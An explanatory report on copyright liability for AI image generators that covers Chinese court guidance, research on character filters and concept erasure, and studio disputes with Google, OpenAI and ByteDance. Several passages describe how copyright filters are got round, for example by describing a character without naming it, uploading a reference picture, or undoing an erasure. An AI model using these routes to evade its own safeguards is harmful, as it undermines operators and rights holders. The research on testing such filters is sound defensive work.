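Soon after the Guangzhou ruling, the American law professor Shubha Ghosh (2024) asked in *Ultrainfringing* how much filtering the court required and what triggered the duty to filter. The phrase "reasonable care" in the judgments doesn't make clear whether an operator must check every upload or how many nicknames it must block.

A small firm may also struggle to pay for the work. Damages of RMB 10,000 or 30,000 are modest, but a firm learns little from a lawsuit over one character about the thousands of others its generator can draw. If it has to monitor all of them, it needs staff or software that a large company already has. In the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, 程 (2026) warns that strict liability for everyone would crush small developers and open-source communities before it hurt the big firms.

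The courts reply that a provider with less control has a smaller duty. The Guangzhou judges called for "reasonable and affordable precautions" and said it would be unwise to overburden a young industry. In March 2026 a senior judge of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, endorsed the approach taken in the Ultraman litigation. 奚, 程 and colleagues (2026), in *最高法详解“奥特曼”图侵权案 正起草文件规范AI生成物独创性认定*, report that a provider's duty should stay reasonable and match its ability to manage information.

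A duty that varies between platforms addresses the complaint about cost better than the one about vagueness. A two-person site that rents a model can probably manage a list of names, a complaints form and a warning. A platform that trains LoRAs, recommends them on its homepage and pays users to share them should expect to review uploads. Firms between these two will find it harder to tell what a judge would expect, because the duty varies.

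### The Supreme People's Court's guidance of 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes, in 24 articles. Under Article 12, which covers copyright, courts should consider the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's role in making the picture, the precautions taken and the profits, according to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). The Hangzhou court used largely the same factors.

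The guidance also sets out what each party must prove. The copyright owner must show that the defendant's AI generated the picture and that the picture is substantially similar to the work, as Judge Li Jian explained to 孟 (2026), in *最高法发布重要《意见》*. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. This helps owners considerably because they can rarely see any of that information, though a site like Tab may not be able to see it either.

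Zhou Jiahai, another official of the court, said that nobody can require a provider to predict, review and block every infringing output in advance, because the provider cannot know what users will type and the volume is too great. The provider does have to act once a rights holder notifies it, as 刘 (2026) reports in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？*. The remark offers operators limited reassurance, because Zhou was explaining Article 7 of 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), which concerns personality rights such as reputation and privacy. Article 12 has its own list of factors, and a platform with an Ultraman category on its homepage would be unwise to wait for a notice before acting.

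Acting only after learning of an infringement may sometimes be enough, as in a case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model the same month. A company searched for its own drama series on an AI search engine, and the top result was a link to a pirated copy on someone else's cloud storage. The court held that the search company was not liable because it had registered its algorithm with the authorities and dealt with the link promptly once it knew. According to 法治日报's *网络治理要平衡技术创新和权利保护* (2026), the court said a search provider's duty of care should match its advantages in algorithms and data. Unlike an image generator, though, the search engine had only linked to a copy, not made one.

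The guidance does not settle whether unlicensed training infringes copyright, as MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) notes. For now, the drafters plan to guide lower courts through reference cases, according to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

It is also unclear how the guidance applies to people who give LoRAs away. Courts may excuse those who offer open-source code modules for free and disclose the modules' functions and safety risks. A LoRA consists of weights rather than code, so this exception may not cover it. Even if it does, courts would be unlikely to excuse someone for sharing a file whose only purpose is to draw Ultraman.

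Some operators may eventually have to go beyond filters and change the model itself. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, the law professor Xiong Qi argues that the safe harbour rules should apply to AI platforms by analogy, and that the necessary measures can include altering the relevant weights if a particular prompt reliably reproduces a protected work. That would amount to concept erasure. A developer could attempt it, but a site that rents its model, as Tab did, would have to ask its supplier.

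## Tests of filters on fifty famous characters

The Guangzhou court wanted ordinary prompts to stop producing Ultraman, but it didn't explain how to measure that. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offered one way. The researchers asked image generators for fifty famous characters, from Batman to Pikachu, and counted how many appeared with and without various safeguards.

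### Two scores for each safeguard

Sarna and colleagues point out that a generator that produced only random noise would never infringe copyright but would be useless. Luxi He and colleagues therefore scored each safeguard both on how many characters it let through and on how well the images still matched the user's request.

The first score, DETECT, is the number of the fifty characters that appear in the generated pictures. The team generated a picture for each character and asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, whether it showed a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six of the researchers also labelled 200 pictures, and GPT-4V's answers matched the majority label on 82.5% of them. Its accuracy fell to 69% when the question named the character, perhaps because the name made GPT-4V more likely to answer yes.

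The second score, CONS, measures whether the user still gets roughly what she asked for. The team gave each character $C$ a general description $s(C)$, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Another model then estimated the probability that the picture fitted the description, and the team averaged the results:

$$\text{CONS}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{C}P\big(\text{yes}\mid \text{picture for } C,\ \text{"Does this figure show } s(C)\text{?"}\big)$$

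A generator given the characters' names scored about 0.75 on CONS, and one given scrambled names scored about 0.33. A good safeguard brings DETECT close to zero and keeps CONS near 0.75. CONS is a generous measure of satisfaction, since a user who asked for Mickey and got an unknown cartoon mouse counts as satisfied, even if the user wanted Mickey specifically.

### Characters that nobody named

Most of the tests used Playground v2.5, an open model. Given the names, it produced about 30 of the 50 characters. Given descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name, it still produced about 24. Much shorter prompts could also work. For example, "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. DALL·E 3 refused requests that named a character but sometimes drew the character from a description.

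This follows from how the models learn. Most of the video game plumbers in the training pictures are presumably Mario. When a prompt mentions one and the picture is still mostly noise, the model's best guess at the finished picture is therefore Mario, even though the user may have had no particular character in mind.

How often a model draws a character from a description alone depends heavily on the character. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, asked five people to judge pictures of six characters. Stable Diffusion XL drew the character every time the prompt gave the name. When the prompt only described the character, it drew Superman in 93.8% of pictures and Mario in 9.6%. On that model, a filter that blocked names would have protected Mario fairly well but Superman very little.

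### Rewriting the prompt

In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the user's request with a safer one before the image generator receives it. Luxi He and colleagues imitated DALL·E 3's rewriting system by giving GPT-4 an adapted copy of what they believed were that system's instructions. They instructed GPT-4 to describe a different character in detail, changing the colours, hair or other features.

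Rewriting the prompts cut DETECT from about 30 to 14. CONS rose slightly, probably because the rewritten prompts contained more detail. In one example, GPT-4 replaced "Mario" with a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red shirt, blue overalls and a red cap, which removed the name but kept nearly everything that makes him recognisable. More generally, rewrites that failed contained more of the words that usually accompany the character in training captions.

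### Negative prompts

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in the formula for classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde{e}=(1+w)\,\hat{e}(x_t,c)-w\,\hat{e}(x_t,n)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $n$ is the list of unwanted words and $w$ is the guidance strength. In their tests, He and colleagues used a setting equivalent to $w=2$, so at each step the generator took three times the noise prediction for the prompt and subtracted twice the prediction for the unwanted words. This triples the strength of features associated only with the prompt, leaves features associated with both at their ordinary strength, and pushes the picture away from features associated only with the unwanted words.

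The formula also shows why a negative prompt does little on its own. If the user types "Mario" and the operator makes "Mario" the negative prompt, the two predictions are identical. Three times that prediction minus twice the same prediction leaves the ordinary, unguided prediction for Mario. The character may look less polished, but the generator still draws him. If the operator first rewrites the prompt to ask for a man in overalls, the two predictions differ, and the subtraction can remove some of the features that identify him as Mario.

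The results on Playground fit this explanation:

| Safeguard | Characters that appeared, out of 50 | CONS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Character's name as negative prompt | 23.7 | 0.76 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, with the name as negative prompt | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, with the name and ten associated words as negative prompt | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The associated words named features such as Mario's red hat. The phrase "copyrighted character" had no effect as a negative prompt, presumably because few captions use it and the model never learned what such characters look like as a group.

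The full combination also cut the number of characters from 33 to about 2 on Stable Diffusion XL. It worked less well on VideoFusion, a video generator, where the number fell from 28 to 11. All these tests assumed that the operator knew which name to put in the negative prompt. That is easy if the user has typed the name, but if the user only describes the character, a detector has to identify it first, and detectors sometimes make mistakes.

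### Choosing the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, added another step, based on the idea that copyright protects a distinctive drawing more strongly than a commonplace one. Their method, PREGen, makes several pictures for each request and returns the most ordinary. It rewrites the user's prompt, produces 20 variations of the rewritten version and generates a picture from each, using negative prompts throughout. It then chooses the picture with the smallest average distance from the others:

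$$y^{*}=\arg\min_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $n$ is 20, and $d$ is 1 minus the CLIP similarity of two pictures. If a user asks for a character with a moustache, most of the 20 pictures will show various men with moustaches. One with Mario's cap, gloves and overalls would be far from the rest, so PREGen would discard it. The method fails if most of the pictures show Mario, because he is then the most typical result. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "Italian plumber" was strongly associated with Mario, so they vary the wording of the prompt.

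They repeated the fifty-character test on three models:

| Safeguard | Share of characters that appeared, given their names | Share that appeared, given descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0–82.6% | 26.6–27.4% |
| Rewriting with a negative prompt | 2.6–13.4% | 1.4–2.6% |
| PREGen | 0.6–6.6% | 0–2.0% |

When PREGen received descriptions, no characters appeared on two of the three models, but on the third it did no better than the older method. The results with no characters each come from 150 pictures, made in three runs through the list. If PREGen actually let characters through 2% of the time, about one test of this size in 20 would still find none.

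The scores also depend on who runs the test. Using the same fifty names and no safeguard, He and colleagues counted about 30 characters on Playground, while Chiba-Okabe and Su counted 39. A different version of the detector could explain much of the gap. Comparisons between safeguards within one paper are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

PREGen keeps one of every 20 pictures it makes. Each Playground picture took about five seconds in tests by He and colleagues, so making 20 in a row would take about 100 seconds. With ten pictures, PREGen did about as well as the older method or better, though making more pictures tended to improve its results. Chiba-Okabe and Su also found that PREGen can stray further from details of the user's prompt, even when CONS is high.

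### Checking the finished picture

Wang and colleagues define an output filter's test as a comparison with a reference collection. A picture $x$ fails if

$$L(x,X_c)<\tau$$

where $X_c$ is a set of genuine pictures of character $c$, $L$ is a measure of distance and $\tau$ is the limit. The similarity scores from the extraction experiments could supply $L$. The operator then has to choose $\tau$. A low limit misses Spider-Man in a pose that isn't in the collection, while a high one stops any acrobat in a red and blue costume. Somebody also has to collect the pictures for each character and add new costumes as they appear.

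Wang and colleagues considered the existing distance measures too unreliable to judge infringement, so they used human judges. Their own filter, TRIM, uses GPT-4V instead of a distance measure. It gives GPT-4V a list of protected characters and asks whether the picture infringes the rights in any of them. If GPT-4V finds that it does, TRIM generates the picture again with that character's name as the negative prompt. On Stable Diffusion XL, this cut the share of pictures showing Spider-Man from 76.6% to 5.8%, and the share showing Superman from 93.8% to 6.4%.

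They also tried skipping the check and putting every protected name in the negative prompt each time. Spider-Man then appeared in 42.6% of the pictures. A long list of names probably pushes the picture in many directions at once, so the push away from Spider-Man is weak. Checking which character has appeared therefore helps an operator a lot.

Checking and redoing pictures takes time. In measurements by He and colleagues, Playground took 5.1 seconds to make a picture and GPT-4V took 3.8 seconds to check it. At those speeds, a harmless request would take about 9 seconds instead of 5, and one that TRIM had to redo would take about 14. A smaller classifier built only for this task would be quicker. Wang and colleagues also found that the replacement pictures matched the prompts slightly less well.

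*InGuard*, by Zeyu Wang, Xiaodan Li and colleagues (2026), moved the check earlier. About halfway through denoising, a classifier examines an estimate of the finished picture, based on the model's noise prediction. If it finds a protected character, the generator stops, which saves at least half of the denoising steps. On F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms, the early check was only 0.3 to 1.7 points worse than a check on the finished picture.

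### Erasing a character from the weights

Concept erasure also covers downloaded models, which these filters don't reach. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the developer chooses a replacement for the unwanted character. For example, a generic robot might replace R2D2, the *Star Wars* robot.

ChatGPT first writes 200 prompts about robots, and the original model makes 1,000 pictures from them. The developer then replaces "robot" with "R2D2" in each prompt and trains the model on the altered pairs. In simplified form, training minimises

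$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{e}(x_t,c^*)-\mathrm{sg}[\hat{e}(x_t,c)]\big\|\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{e}(x_t,c)-e\big\|$$

The prompt $c^*$ is for R2D2 and $c$ is for a robot. The first term makes the model's noise prediction for R2D2 match its prediction for a robot. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the robot prediction fixed, so training moves the R2D2 prediction toward it. The second term is ordinary training on robot pictures, which preserves the model's ability to draw robots. Here $e$ is the real noise, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The procedure takes about five minutes per character.

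The same method can remove a memorised picture. The developer trains the model so that prompts that returned the copy produce the same kind of images as similar prompts that didn't. This took more care, because many paraphrases of the original caption also returned the copy.

A model that can no longer draw R2D2 should still be able to draw other robots, including BB-8 from the same films. Kumari and colleagues first trained the model to do badly on the unwanted character, but this also worsened its pictures of related subjects. Training it to match the character to a replacement preserved them much better. A version of this method that was harder to circumvent preserved them slightly less well.

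Erased concepts can come back. The training changes how the model responds to a set of prompts and may leave much of what the model learned about R2D2 in place. Kumari and colleagues found that one version of their method was easy to circumvent, and the character then reappeared. A developer who erases a character therefore still needs an output filter wherever it runs the model itself. Erasure may not settle a legal claim over the weights either. The Munich court treated song lyrics as stored in a model because users could extract them, and a character's owner could make the same argument if the character reappears.

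### Newer models and their filters

The models in the fifty-character test are now old, but newer ones still draw famous characters readily. The Alibaba team tried five open models, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2, on about 500 prompts for each of five characters. With no filter, Doraemon appeared in 82.6 to 94.0% of the pictures, depending on the model, SpongeBob in 72.3 to 90.6%, and Elsa from *Frozen* in 21.6 to 67.4%. The detector had instructions to count only close matches.

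The broadest recent test is Sony AI's *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026). It covered 14 models in March 2026, using 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The three open models refused no prompts. Refusal rates for the eleven commercial models ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Every model produced a recognisable character, celebrity or logo for more than 10% of the prompts, and six did so for more than 40%.

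Names still made a large difference. Averaged over all the models, about half of the prompts with a name produced a recognisable result, compared with 27 to 28% of those with only a description. The three strictest models, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of prompts with names. Most of the named prompts that got through asked for logos, which these models almost never refused, so a company that blocks the names of superheroes evidently doesn't always block those of brands.

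Hoag and colleagues also used a vision model to judge the pictures, and it made many mistakes. In a test on 14,809 labelled images, its accuracy was 67.7% and its F1 score was 71.3. These figures imply that it recognised about 86% of the images that contained the character, person or logo in question, but also flagged nearly half of those that did not. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since an image without the logo in question could contain another one. Even so, the true share of recognisable pictures could be well below the reported one. The refusal rates don't have this problem, because the companies' own systems reported each refusal.

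The prompts that named a character also stated the franchise or category, such as "DC Comics", which may have made them easier to block and so raised the refusal rates. Sony owns film and game characters, so it has an interest in showing that other companies' filters are weak. But it published the wording of its prompts and its detector's errors in some detail, which makes the study easier to check than most companies' statements about their own filters.

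### What happens with a million requests

A filter that makes few mistakes in a test can make many in use, because most requests have nothing to do with protected characters. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 1% of them seek a protected character. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the rest:

| | Requests for a protected character | All other requests |
|---|---|---|
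| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Stopped | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Let through | 500 | 970,200 |

The filter stops 29,300 requests, and only about a third of them are for protected characters. In general, if a share $p$ of requests seek a character, and the filter catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly stops a share $f$ of the others, the share of refusals that are correct is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

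The better of two prompt detectors that He and colleagues tested caught 93.68% of descriptions of characters and wrongly flagged 3.32% of ordinary prompts. They reported 95% accuracy, which was right for a test with 200 prompts of each kind. On the imaginary service, the detector would miss 632 requests for characters and wrongly flag 32,868 other prompts, so only 22% of the prompts it flagged would be requests for characters.

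Catching more requests for protected characters would barely raise the share of refusals that are correct. Even if the filter caught all 10,000, only about a third of its refusals would be correct if it still blocked 2% of other requests. Cutting those false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share to 83%. The share also depends on how often users request protected characters. On a fan-art site where 10% of requests seek one, 84% of the original filter's refusals would be correct.

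A false alarm does less harm if the service rewrites the request instead of refusing it, as with alarms about memorised prompts. This is a good reason to combine a sensitive detector with a mild response, and to refuse only requests that plainly name a character.

*InGuard* reports that a conventional pair of filters, one for prompts and one for finished pictures, blocked 9.3 to 10.6% of harmless requests. The Alibaba system, which adjusts many risky prompts instead of refusing them, blocked or noticeably altered 2.6 to 4.5%. These figures also include sexual and gory requests, and the team wrote some of the harmless prompts to be borderline. One asked for a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles Doraemon but isn't him. An ordinary service would probably see fewer false alarms.

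The number of false alarms also depends on whose characters are on the list. The Alibaba test covered five characters, and Batman was not one of them, so letting Batman through did not count as a mistake, though Warner Bros. would consider it one.

### Parody, licences and old characters

Even a filter that recognised every character perfectly would stop some lawful pictures. A parody has to remind people of the original, so a good parody of Superman looks enough like him to trigger an output filter. American courts may excuse it as fair use, and European Union law has an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. Both depend on the picture's message and how somebody uses it, but the filter checks only the image. An operator could let users appeal against a refusal, but a person would have to read each appeal, and few users would wait a day for a decision.

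Licensed use is easier to handle. A toy company with a licence for SpongeBob could show the operator its contract, and the operator could switch off the SpongeBob filter for the company's account. The studios may need this too, since some of their staff apparently subscribe to Midjourney. The operator would still have to trust the customer to stay within the contract, which might cover plastic figures but not T-shirts.

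Older characters cause the most awkward errors. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie*, who has no white gloves, entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2024, so anyone there may draw him. The later Mickey, with gloves, was still protected when a paper by He and colleagues discussed the difference. A filter that blocks the name "Mickey Mouse" stops requests for both. An output filter could in principle compare pictures only with the later version, but a change of pose may alter a drawing more than the differences between the two versions do.

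Snow White, Cinderella and Peter Pan, who are also among the fifty characters, are older than Disney's films about them. Anyone may draw a Snow White based on the Grimms' fairy tale, as long as the drawing doesn't take too much from Disney's design. *InGuard* handles this better than most tests because its detector has to ignore public-domain figures and count a princess only if her hair and headwear match Disney's classic version. By that standard, the five models drew the protected Snow White in 37 to 66% of the pictures when a prompt named her. A filter that blocked her name would also have stopped the other pictures, which didn't match the protected version.

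## How Google, OpenAI and ByteDance handled requests for film characters

Researchers who test filters start with a fixed list of characters, but a company that runs a generator has to decide whose characters to block and whether to wait for their owners to complain. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Hollywood complained to OpenAI, Google and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, about tools that produced film characters on request. All three then tightened their filters, though they differed in how quickly they acted and whom they protected.

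### Disney's letter to Google

Disney's lawyers sent Google a 32-page letter on 10 December 2025. They objected to pictures and videos from the chatbot Gemini, the image generators Imagen and Nano Banana, and the video generator Veo. They also called Google a "virtual vending machine", TechYes reported, a phrase Disney had already used about Midjourney. The complaint covered franchises from *The Lion King* to *Star Wars*, according to 9to5Google. Disney added that some of the pictures carried the Gemini brand, falsely suggesting that Disney had endorsed them, according to Tech Edition (2025). This objection concerns trade marks more than copyright.

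Disney's main demands were that Google stop copying, displaying and distributing the characters, stop training models on them, build safeguards into the models, and keep the characters out of AI content on services such as YouTube. A letter like this has no legal force of its own, as Android Authority's *Disney tells Google to stop using its characters in AI images* (2025) points out, but Disney could cite it in a later lawsuit as evidence that any further infringement was wilful.

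Google replied that it trained its AI on public data from the open web and had built extra copyright controls. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* quotes Google's two examples, Google-Extended and Content ID. A website can list Google-Extended in its robots.txt file to keep its pages out of Gemini's training. Content ID compares videos uploaded to YouTube with reference files from copyright owners, who can block a match or take the advertising income.

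Neither Google-Extended nor Content ID deals with the main complaint. Disney can use Google-Extended on its own websites but not on the millions of other pages that show Elsa, and the setting doesn't affect models already trained on images of her. Content ID works best on copies of existing footage. It doesn't check the images Gemini generates, and a new picture of Elsa in a kitchen may not match any reference file.

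### What testers found

For several weeks the letter made little visible difference. Gemini still produced Disney characters for Android Authority on 13 and 23 December. In January 2026, reporters at Deadline, a film trade publication, asked for Yoda, Iron Man, Elsa and Winnie-the-Pooh and received high-quality pictures of all four. By February, Gemini was refusing such requests with a message citing "concerns from third-party content providers". It refused all of Android Authority's direct and indirect requests for Disney characters.

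Other testers found gaps in Gemini's blocking of Disney characters. Haughton's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* reports that Gemini refused requests for Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana but readily generated Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck at Disney's parks. Reporters also found that Gemini could still return a Disney character when the request included an uploaded picture. A filter that checks only the text of a request would miss such cases, because the picture can supply the character without anyone naming it.

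Haughton noticed that most of the refusals seemed to involve brands Disney had bought, such as Marvel and *Star Wars*, but Elsa, Bambi and Moana are Disney's own. Another possible explanation is that Google didn't block Mickey and Minnie because their 1928 versions are in the public domain in the United States. That doesn't explain Donald Duck, who first appeared in 1934 and is still protected, and Haughton's pictures showed the characters in Disney's official styles. An oversight seems at least as likely.

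Android Authority also asked Gemini for a picture of Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and its parent NBCUniversal, and Gemini produced one. Universal is suing Midjourney alongside Disney, so Google must have known that it objected to AI pictures of its characters. The most likely reason Gemini treated the two studios' characters differently is that Disney had sent Google a letter.

These tests were small and informal. Haughton succeeded in three of eight attempts, but he chose the characters himself, so the filter's overall failure rate was not necessarily 38%. Even if Gemini refused all of 20 randomly chosen requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The tests are still good evidence that Google changed something between January and February, and that the change covered some of Disney's characters better than others.

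As far as outsiders can tell, Google met only some of Disney's demands. It blocked requests for many of the characters and reportedly removed some AI-generated videos from YouTube. It had defended its use of public data for training, and blocking requests does not change the model.

### OpenAI and the Ghibli pictures

In 2023, long before it licensed any film characters, OpenAI said its new DALL·E 3 image generator would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. It kept a similar refusal in the GPT-4o image generator, which it added to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Within a day or two, users had filled social media with family photographs, memes and news pictures redrawn with the soft colours and rounded faces of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture to an image in that style.

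OpenAI told reporters that it refused to imitate the styles of individual living artists but permitted broader studio styles. That distinction works fairly well for a studio whose look came from hundreds of people over decades, but badly for Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki was 84 at the time and had directed most of its best-known films. Under OpenAI's rule, typing Miyazaki's name should produce a refusal, but typing the studio's name could produce a picture in much the same style.

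Copyright law would not have required either refusal, because it doesn't protect style. A picture of somebody's wedding with Ghibli-like faces probably doesn't infringe the studio's copyright, but a picture of Totoro, the large furry spirit from one of its films, might well. OpenAI was therefore stricter than the law for individual artists and roughly followed it for a studio. Whether OpenAI had copied Ghibli's films to train the model is a separate question that can't be settled from the pictures alone.

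### Sora and the opt-out rule

OpenAI took a bigger legal risk with Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, launched on 30 September 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that copyright owners had to opt out to keep their works out of users' videos. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) gives the example of a user who put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought OpenAI was opening itself up to lawsuits "in particular cases", according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025).

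Unlike the European opt-out from data mining, OpenAI's opt-out was not based on a legal exception. No American rule lets a company show Ronald McDonald to the public until McDonald's complains, so OpenAI would have needed fair use or another defence for each video.

OpenAI began to back down three days after the launch, when Altman promised rights holders "more granular control" over their characters (Newsio, 2025). He compared the new controls to the opt-in rule for real people's likenesses and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through. He also said many rights holders were excited about what he called interactive fan fiction, and that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed it.

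That did not satisfy the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group of the major Hollywood studios. Three days later, its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement on the service "remains their responsibility – not rightsholders’". At the end of October, CODA, a Japanese trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop training Sora 2 on its members' works without permission. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that letting owners object later does not free a company from liability.

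By December, the two largest American chatbots had reversed how they handled requests for copyrighted characters. Android Authority found that ChatGPT refused to draw them, while Gemini would draw Mickey Mouse, Black Panther or Darth Vader.

### The Disney licence

The day after its letter to Google, Disney announced that it would license its characters to OpenAI for three years. Disney said users of Sora and ChatGPT Images could generate more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, probably from early 2026. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, receive warrants to buy more shares, become a large customer, and show selected videos on Disney+.

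Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said he had treated OpenAI and Google differently because OpenAI had agreed to respect Disney's content through a licensing fee and safety guardrails, while talks with Google had gone nowhere, Fortune (2025) reported. An industry source suggested that the letter was also meant to rein in other AI companies before the deal became public. The two motives fit together, since OpenAI's licence would have been worth less if anyone could generate the same characters with Gemini for free.

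The licence would have made OpenAI's filters more complicated. It covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded actors' faces and voices. A user could have generated an illustrated Luke Skywalker but not one with the face of Mark Hamill, who played him. The filter would have had to recognise the character, check that he was on Disney's list, and then determine whether the picture looked too much like the actor. It would also have had to keep blocking Superman and every other character whose owner had not agreed to a licence.

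The law professor Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that the deal was "very bad" for Midjourney because it made paying for a licence look like the responsible standard for an AI company. It could also have helped the studios argue in their lawsuits that unlicensed copying costs them licence fees.

The standard did not last long. On 24 March 2026, a little over three months after the announcement, OpenAI said it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products, rather than to copyright. Sora's downloads had also fallen 45% by January. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the website and app were to close on 26 April and the service for outside developers on 24 September.

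Disney's licence ended with Sora, although the announced deal had also covered still images in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it and Disney were winding down the partnership, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) added that the deal had been entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. That seems to contradict Iger's account of a fee, unless he meant the warrants. Disney had announced the deal as subject to final contracts and approvals, and City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset* concluded that the partnership seemed to have ended before it properly began. Disney dropped its planned investment but said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms", according to ScreenHub's *Disney exits major deal with OpenAI following sudden closure of Sora*.

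The deal is now less useful to the studios as evidence in a lawsuit. It still suggests that Disney was willing to license characters for AI pictures and that a large developer wanted them. But it shows very little about price, because nobody can work out a normal fee from an unfinished exchange of shares, warrants and software contracts.

OpenAI closed Sora but kept its image generator. The current version, ChatGPT Images 2.5, checks uploaded pictures as well as prompts and outputs. This should help with the kind of gap reporters found in Gemini, but OpenAI's description doesn't show how many of a studio's characters still get past the checks.

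### ByteDance and Seedance 2.0

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0, a video generator, on 12 February 2026 through its Dreamina platform and its AI assistant Doubao. Google and OpenAI had already faced the same dispute. Users were soon sharing clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob, and a realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral. According to Screen Daily, the MPA alleged that in a single day ByteDance had used American works without permission on a massive scale, and said the service had no "meaningful safeguards".

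Six studios sent letters to ByteDance. Disney called the use of its characters a "virtual smash-and-grab" and Warner Bros. wrote of "a deliberate design choice", according to ArcaMax. On 20 February, the MPA sent its first letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The letter also covered ByteDance's image generator, Seedream 5.0 Lite. The Decoder reported that SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, joined the protest over the use of its members' faces, and that Japan opened an investigation into the use of anime characters.

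By 16 February ByteDance had promised to strengthen its safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). The company told the BBC that it was working to prevent unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users". The studios, however, blamed ByteDance itself. They said it had trained the model on their films and released it without protection, and the MPA argued that the infringement was a feature of the model rather than a fault.

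The new version arrived in late March in CapCut, ByteDance's video editor. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that CapCut would block copyrighted characters and refuse to make videos from pictures showing real faces. ByteDance also added marks that identify the videos as AI-generated, said it would look for infringement without waiting for complaints, and hired an outside firm to attack the safeguards before release. It offered the model first to paying users in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, and left out the United States.

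Testers could still get figures that strongly suggested a famous character or person without quite reproducing one. This matters more the closer the figure is to the original, since a near-copy of Shrek probably infringes and a generic green ogre does not. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* says it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards applied when people used Seedance through other companies' software. If they did not, anyone CapCut refused could use the same model elsewhere.

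Even a filter that blocks most requests can let many through when a service has enough users. CapCut reports more than 400 million monthly users. If 1% of them eventually asked Seedance for one film character a month, and the filter stopped 98% of those requests, users would still receive 80,000 clips of protected characters every month.

No studio had sued over Seedance 2.0 by mid-July, according to Atlas Cloud (2026), a vendor with a commercial interest in the model. On 31 July ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which accepts up to 30 pictures, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material for a single request (ByteDance, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026). Any of these files could present a character without naming it, so a filter has to check far more than the prompt. Deadline's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* still reported research finding that Seedance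 2.5 was blocking Hollywood's characters.

The MPA seems to have been satisfied too. On 17 August it signed a memorandum of understanding with ByteDance covering Seedance and Seedream in CapCut, Dreamina and TikTok. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) quotes Rivkin praising months of "constructive engagement". Six months earlier he had accused ByteDance of disregarding the law. The two sides did not share specific details, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, so outsiders don't know which characters are covered, how many failures the studios will accept, or what happens if ByteDance falls short. The announcement also did not publicly settle the complaint about training.

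### Who acted first and who gained

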